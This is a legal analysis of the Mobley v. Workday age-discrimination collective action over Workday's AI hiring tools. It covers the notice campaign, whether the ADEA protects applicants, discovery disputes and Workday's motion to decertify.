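In stage 3, the parties ask the bank for its records of how Workday's AI treated Anna's application. If CSM graded her "low" and the bank received that grade, she probably belongs in the collective. She does not belong if CSM graded her "strong", or if the bank first switched CSM on in 2024, because then no AI assessed her 2023 application.

If none of the three employers had been on the list, the administrator would have told Anna that she was not currently eligible. She could then have asked the plaintiffs' lawyers to take the matter to Lin. The plan gave the lawyers 14 days after receiving the administrator's final list to identify people it had wrongly excluded, and then gave the parties another 14 days to try to agree.

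The second stage screens applicants only roughly because it checks employers instead of individual applications. An applicant needs only one listed employer to pass, and the plan did not require Workday to state when each employer had used the AI. The third stage requires the difficult evidence, and Lin put the burden on the plaintiffs to show that the AI had not recommended the members. If the bank no longer has Anna's record, its absence mainly hurts the plaintiffs.

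Under the plan, people still looking for work also had to let employers know that they were joining an age-discrimination case. The ADEA forbids employers to retaliate against applicants for joining such a case, but an applicant who hears nothing back would have great difficulty proving retaliation. Some eligible people may well have decided not to join because of that risk.

### Why the notice went out on social media

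In May, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preferred targeted notice and treated social media as a fallback. In August she chose social media, ruled out notices on Workday's platform and required the plaintiffs to pay for notice. She gave no reasons for these decisions in the August order.

The most likely explanation is that the online form made a list of members less necessary. To build a list, Workday would have had to search applicant records and estimate ages, and the parties would have had to agree on which CSM grades count as a recommendation. With the form, applicants supply their own ages and employers and can consent to the release of their records, and the parties can leave the dispute over grades until the third stage.

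Advertisements miss anyone who doesn't visit the right site or scrolls past them, whereas an email to past applicants would have gone to people known to have used Workday. A notice on Workday's platform would have reached people still applying for jobs there. Lin may have ruled it out because it would also have shown the lawsuit to candidates in the middle of applying to Workday's customers, and Workday had already complained that a broad notice could drive customers away.

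Requiring the plaintiffs to pay for notice is less surprising, because plaintiffs usually bear that cost. The Supreme Court applied that rule to class actions in *Eisen v. Carlisle & Jacquelin* (1974). In Mobley, the size of the notice campaign therefore depended partly on what the plaintiffs' side could afford.

### The campaign and the numbers

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Lin approved a notice plan on 2 December 2025, more than six months after she certified the collective. The deadline to respond was 7 March 2026. The August plan had set a 60-day notice period, so the campaign probably began around 6 January. Rocha (2026), in *Workday Collective Action Lawsuit*, an update to a petition about AI in hiring software, reproduced the notice's heading on 14 January. The notice was addressed to everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since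 24 September 2020. That group is broader than the collective, so it was left to be narrowed by the administrator and at later stages of the case.

On 17 February, the plaintiffs' law firms, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks (2026), issued a press release that directed people to a case website and gave 7 March as the deadline to opt in. Callaham, in *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism*, also told readers they could submit a consent form through the site. Under the August plan, however, people would complete a preliminary form during the notice period and file their consent only after the administrator had checked that form. Either the final plan combined these steps or the publicity simplified them.

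The delay before notice went out may matter for people with older claims. In August Lin told the parties to discuss whether Workday would argue that some members had joined too late, or whether Mobley's filing date applied to everyone. If each person's deadline kept running until they filed a consent form, the months spent negotiating the plan counted toward that deadline.

More than 15,000 people had joined by November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. The August plan required the administrator to give the parties weekly totals of eligible and ineligible applicants, and then a confidential list of everyone eligible. Neither side appears to have published the totals, so it is unclear how many people filled in the form or passed the check.

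Those missing figures would help explain why the collective is so much smaller than Workday forecast. About one person in 13,000 joined, if the "hundreds of millions" it predicted means at least 200 million. If the administrator turned away most of those who responded, either few of them had applied to employers on Workday's list or they could not remember which of those employers they had applied to. If nearly everyone passed, the advertisements probably reached few people or persuaded few of them to respond.

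## Can the age claim stay together as one case?

Judge Lin has not yet decided whether the age claim can stay together as one case. In 2026 Workday tried to end the claim by arguing that the ADEA does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. It lost, but it can raise the point again on appeal. The more immediate threat is Workday's motion of 10 November 2026 to decertify the collective. Its best argument there is that the plaintiffs have no evidence that Workday's AI assessed most of the people who joined.

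### Applicants or only employees?

The legal dispute is about one sentence of the ADEA. It forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in ways that deprive "any individual" of job opportunities "or otherwise adversely affect his status as an employee" because of age. A neighbouring provision forbids refusing to hire someone because of age, but courts generally read it as covering only intentional discrimination, and Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of that kind in 2024. His ADEA claim therefore depends on whether "any individual" includes an applicant.

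Two federal appeals courts, sitting as full benches, have held that the ADEA's disparate-impact provision does not protect job applicants. The Eleventh Circuit did so in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2016) and the Seventh in *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019). Dale Kleber, a 58-year-old lawyer, had applied for a job limited to people with no more than seven years' experience. The Seventh Circuit reasoned that the words "or otherwise" tie the whole provision to people who already have a "status as an employee". It also noted that in 1972 Congress added applicants to the matching provision of Title VII, the main federal law on race and sex discrimination at work, but did not change the ADEA. HR Dive reported that Workday relied on both decisions in January 2026 and pointed out that the Supreme Court had declined to review either.

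AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, and its charity, AARP Foundation (2026), filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs. They argue that an employer breaks the law by sorting its employees in a way that harms any individual, including someone it has not hired, and that Congress would have had no reason to write "any individual" if it had meant to protect only employees. They also cited *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court established disparate impact under Title VII at a time when that law's wording matched the ADEA's.

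Workday has trouble explaining the phrase "any individual" in the statute, as Mobley does with "status as an employee." The 1972 amendment is probably Workday's best evidence, though the dissenters in *Kleber* replied that the Senate had described it as confirming existing law. *Griggs* helps the plaintiffs less than it might seem to, because the workers who sued already had jobs at Duke Power.

### The rulings of March and July 2026

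Lin first rejected Workday's argument that the ADEA does not cover applicants mainly because it came too late. An amended complaint in January 2026 let the company raise the argument again, and she rejected it again on 6 March. According to HR Dive (2026), Workday relied on Congress's failed attempts to amend the law to cover applicants. Lin responded that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. A failed bill is poor evidence of what the existing law covers, since some legislators may have thought the bill unnecessary.

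Workday also challenged *Rabin*, a 2017 ruling from the same district, which Lin had followed in 2024. It argued that *Rabin* was no longer good law after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous laws. Lin answered that *Rabin* had not depended on deference. She added that courts can still give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive, and that she was persuaded by the EEOC's longstanding view that the ADEA covers applicants. That second reason may not last, because the government has told the EEOC to stop using disparate impact, and the agency's view would carry much less weight if it reversed its interpretation.

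In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing summed up the March order as "not much, carry on" and called Workday's arguments sketchy. She is right that the order left the case roughly where it was. But she does not discuss *Villarreal* or *Kleber*, in which two full appeals courts accepted an argument that a third could well accept too. No Ninth Circuit decision bound Lin on the question, and *Rabin* is another trial judge's ruling, in a case that settled before an appeals court could review it.

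Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately. A party normally has to wait until the case is over, but a trial judge can make an exception for a disputed legal question if answering it early may help end the case sooner. By 1 July the plaintiffs had amended their complaint again, but Workday told Lin that an appeal was still needed, according to Mealey's *Workday* (2026). Lin refused within days. She found that an appeal would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation", Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reported.

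A win for Workday would end the age collective, which exists only under the ADEA, but the claims about race, sex and disability would continue, and so might a version of the age claim under state law. On 22 June Lin had allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that she relied on the allegation that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. She held that state law can cover such conduct wherever the applicant lives. The state claims include age, so they give the plaintiffs a fallback if the Ninth Circuit eventually adopts *Kleber*.

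### The test at the second stage

Mobley now needs evidence, not just plausible allegations, that the members are similarly situated. Without it, the collective could be decertified, as happened in *Campbell v. City of Los Angeles*, which sets the test. Police officers there alleged an unwritten, department-wide policy of discouraging overtime claims. The Ninth Circuit upheld decertification because they had too little evidence that any such policy covered the whole department.

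But under *Campbell*, when the issue that members share is also part of the merits, a judge should not dissolve the collective merely because the defendant's evidence seems more convincing. The jury should decide that issue if it could reasonably side with the plaintiffs.

### Did the AI assess the people who joined?

Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000-plus opt-in plaintiffs, "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, Bot Mutiny reported. Workday is exploiting a gap in the joining process, in which the third-party administrator checked employers but not individual applications. Lin's August 2025 plan for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California left the plaintiffs to prove the rest.

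The plaintiffs have to prove that the AI processed each member's application and that it did not recommend the applicant. The first is much easier to prove. If an employer switched on Candidate Skills Match (CSM) in 2022 and the software then graded every application, the date of an application may be enough to show that the AI processed it. To show that the AI did not recommend the applicant, the plaintiffs need the grade, or at least a reliable way to estimate how many members received a poor one. Some applicants will have a result of "pending" or "unable to score", which is hard to describe as an assessment.

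Workday's claim that no opt-in plaintiff has shown an injury traceable to the company largely depends on the same gap. In 2025, when Workday was not disputing the members' right to sue, Lin treated unequal competition as the injury. An applicant whom the AI never assessed did not face it, so Workday is clearly right about such applicants. The dispute is over how many there are.

The plaintiffs' lawyers are partly responsible for the lack of records. Workday gave them a customer list on 7 October 2025. By mid-January they had not subpoenaed any employers, even though they had repeatedly acknowledged that employers' evidence was central to resisting decertification. Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested counsel had been "asleep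 at the wheel" for seven months. She questioned whether they could adequately represent the collective unless they changed their approach or added lawyers.

Counsel disputed the criticism and said the AARP Foundation and others were in "serious discussions" about joining them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026). Counsel also blamed Workday for producing documents late or incompletely. Lin accepted that some extension was probably appropriate, because both sides had expected part of discovery to wait for the notice plan, which became final only in December 2025.

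### Who holds the records?

In May 2025 Lin expected that Workday could retrieve applicants' data, because its contracts with customers make an exception for court orders. But on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles discovery disputes in the case, refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she reasoned that the exception lets Workday comply with an order but does not give it a legal right to obtain the data on demand.

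By then the plaintiffs had subpoenaed some employers, and several had told them to ask Workday instead. Beeler encouraged the parties to reach an agreement. Under her ruling, the plaintiffs can still seek the data from employers, since a court can enforce a subpoena against them, but they may have to pursue employers one at a time. Bot Mutiny notes that neither of Workday's November filings establishes whether its AI scored any particular applicant.

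The plaintiffs could also have used Workday's own tests of its tools for bias. Beeler ruled that the test data are privileged, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the purpose of the testing was legal advice. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by publishing an "AI Fact Sheet" stating that it tests for bias. She held that mentioning the existence of the tests outside the lawsuit did not give up the privilege, so Workday does not have to show the plaintiffs what the tests found.

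Beeler did order Workday to produce the workforce reports it files with the government, because Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring. The reports probably won't help the age claim much, since the standard federal report, the EEO-1, counts employees by race, sex and job category but not by age.

### The missing age data

Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained in discovery contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, the plaintiffs have a serious problem, because to show disparate impact they need to compare how the AI graded older and younger applicants. The opt-in plaintiffs supplied information about themselves on the joining form, but they are all in the older group. The obvious source of data on younger applicants is the employers' records. Where those records lack birthdates, an expert could estimate ages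 from graduation years.

It is less clear that missing age data justify breaking up the collective. In her May 2025 order in the Northern District of California, Judge Lin treated a failure of statistical proof as common to everyone in the collective. The natural result of such a failure is a ruling for Workday on the merits.

She relied on *Stockwell v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), in which police officers over 40 challenged a change in how the city chose investigators. The city attacked the officers' statistics, and the trial judge refused to certify a class. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that weak statistics could hurt the officers on the merits but did not make their claims any less common to the group. This is probably the plaintiffs' best precedent, because it involved the same law and the same theory, and class actions must meet a stricter test than collectives.

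Workday can still distinguish *Stockwell*. Everybody in that case was plainly subject to the city's new policy, while here the parties dispute which applicants the AI scored. Workday can also argue that the second stage requires evidence of a shared policy with a shared effect, and that the plaintiffs cannot offer it without an analysis of age. I think *Stockwell* is the better guide on the missing statistics, but Workday has a much stronger argument about who was scored.

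### The 112 employers and the nearly 500

Workday also compared the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations. Of these, 112 (about 18%) had enabled one of the challenged features and nearly 500 had not, yet the plaintiffs reported the same rejection or silence from both groups.

The comparison weakens the inference that Lin drew in 2024 from the number and timing of Mobley's rejections. If employers without the AI treat applicants the same way, a large number of rejections is weak evidence that the AI caused them.

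It is far weaker as evidence that the AI has no effect. Most applications fail everywhere. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness's testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications.

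Suppose, for illustration, that applicants over 40 receive offers for 7% of their applications at employers without the AI and 5% at employers with it. The AI would be cutting their chances by more than a quarter. But applicants would report 93 failures per hundred applications to the first group of employers and 95 per hundred to the second, a difference nobody could see in a set of declarations. Detecting it would require the large-scale data that the plaintiffs have been trying to get.

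### One system or hundreds of arrangements?

In its remaining arguments, Workday disputes that the members share a common policy. It says again that CSM, Spotlight and Fetch have separate origins and training data, and that each customer turns on and configures the features. It adds that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an employer's agent.

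When Lin certified the collective, she expressly left open whether Workday's features are too different to judge together. Workday's evidence may well show that CSM and Spotlight are. That would be a reason to divide the collective by feature, since everyone CSM graded would still have a great deal in common.

It is harder to tell whether Workday's argument about agency could split the case. In 2025 Lin held that the weight each employer gave to the AI's results did not affect whether the members could sue together, but she was discussing disparate impact. Workday now argues that it is liable under the ADEA only if employers delegated part of their hiring to it. An employer that never looked at the grades arguably delegated nothing. The plaintiffs can respond that the delegated task is the screening itself, which Workday's software performs in the same way whatever the recruiter does next.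 Lin's June ruling gives them some support by analogy, because she held that under California law Workday answers for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. But that ruling rests on a California Supreme Court decision, and the ADEA's wording may lead to a different result.

The plaintiffs set out their own theory in a motion for class certification on 14 September 2026, which proposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. They again allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes. Such training could plausibly explain how a tool could disadvantage older applicants without using their ages, at least where the existing staff are young. A model trained on many employers' combined data would be a common policy, but the theory is risky for the collective because a separate model for each employer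 would support Workday's claim that there is no single system.

Lin is due to hear the class motion and the decertification motion together on 9 March 2027. She could refuse to certify the classes and still keep the collective, because a class seeking damages usually has to show that common questions outweigh individual ones, and a collective does not.

### If the collective breaks up

Lin is not limited to accepting or rejecting Workday's motion in full.

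| Possible decision | Effect on people who joined |
|---|---|
| Keep the collective | They continue together, and a judgment can bind them all, including a loss |
| Narrow it | Those without evidence that the AI assessed them leave, and the rest continue |
| Divide it by feature | Separate groups proceed for CSM, Spotlight and Fetch |
| Decertify it | The opt-in plaintiffs leave and can sue individually, while the named plaintiffs continue |

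Narrowing the collective would fit the August 2025 plan, which required the administrator to warn people that they might still be dismissed after joining. It would also answer Workday's best argument without penalising members who have records. But if the plaintiffs can produce records for only a few hundred people, narrowing would be much like decertification for everyone else.

Decertification would leave open whether Workday's AI is fair. It would be better for members than losing on the merits in one respect, because they would keep the right to sue individually. But few would do so. One applicant's rejections cannot prove disparate impact, so each person would need data on thousands of other applicants and an expert to analyse them, perhaps over a single job. If 1% of the 15,000 members sued anyway, Workday would face about 150 lawsuits over the same software.

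Those who did sue would have to move quickly and choose the court carefully. Filing a consent form pauses the deadline for a person's ADEA claim, but the deadline may start running again once the judge dismisses them from the collective. An applicant who sued in Chicago or Atlanta would face adverse precedent in *Kleber* or *Villarreal*. Workday's home state of California would be a much better choice, as long as the Ninth Circuit leaves Lin's March 2026 ruling in place.
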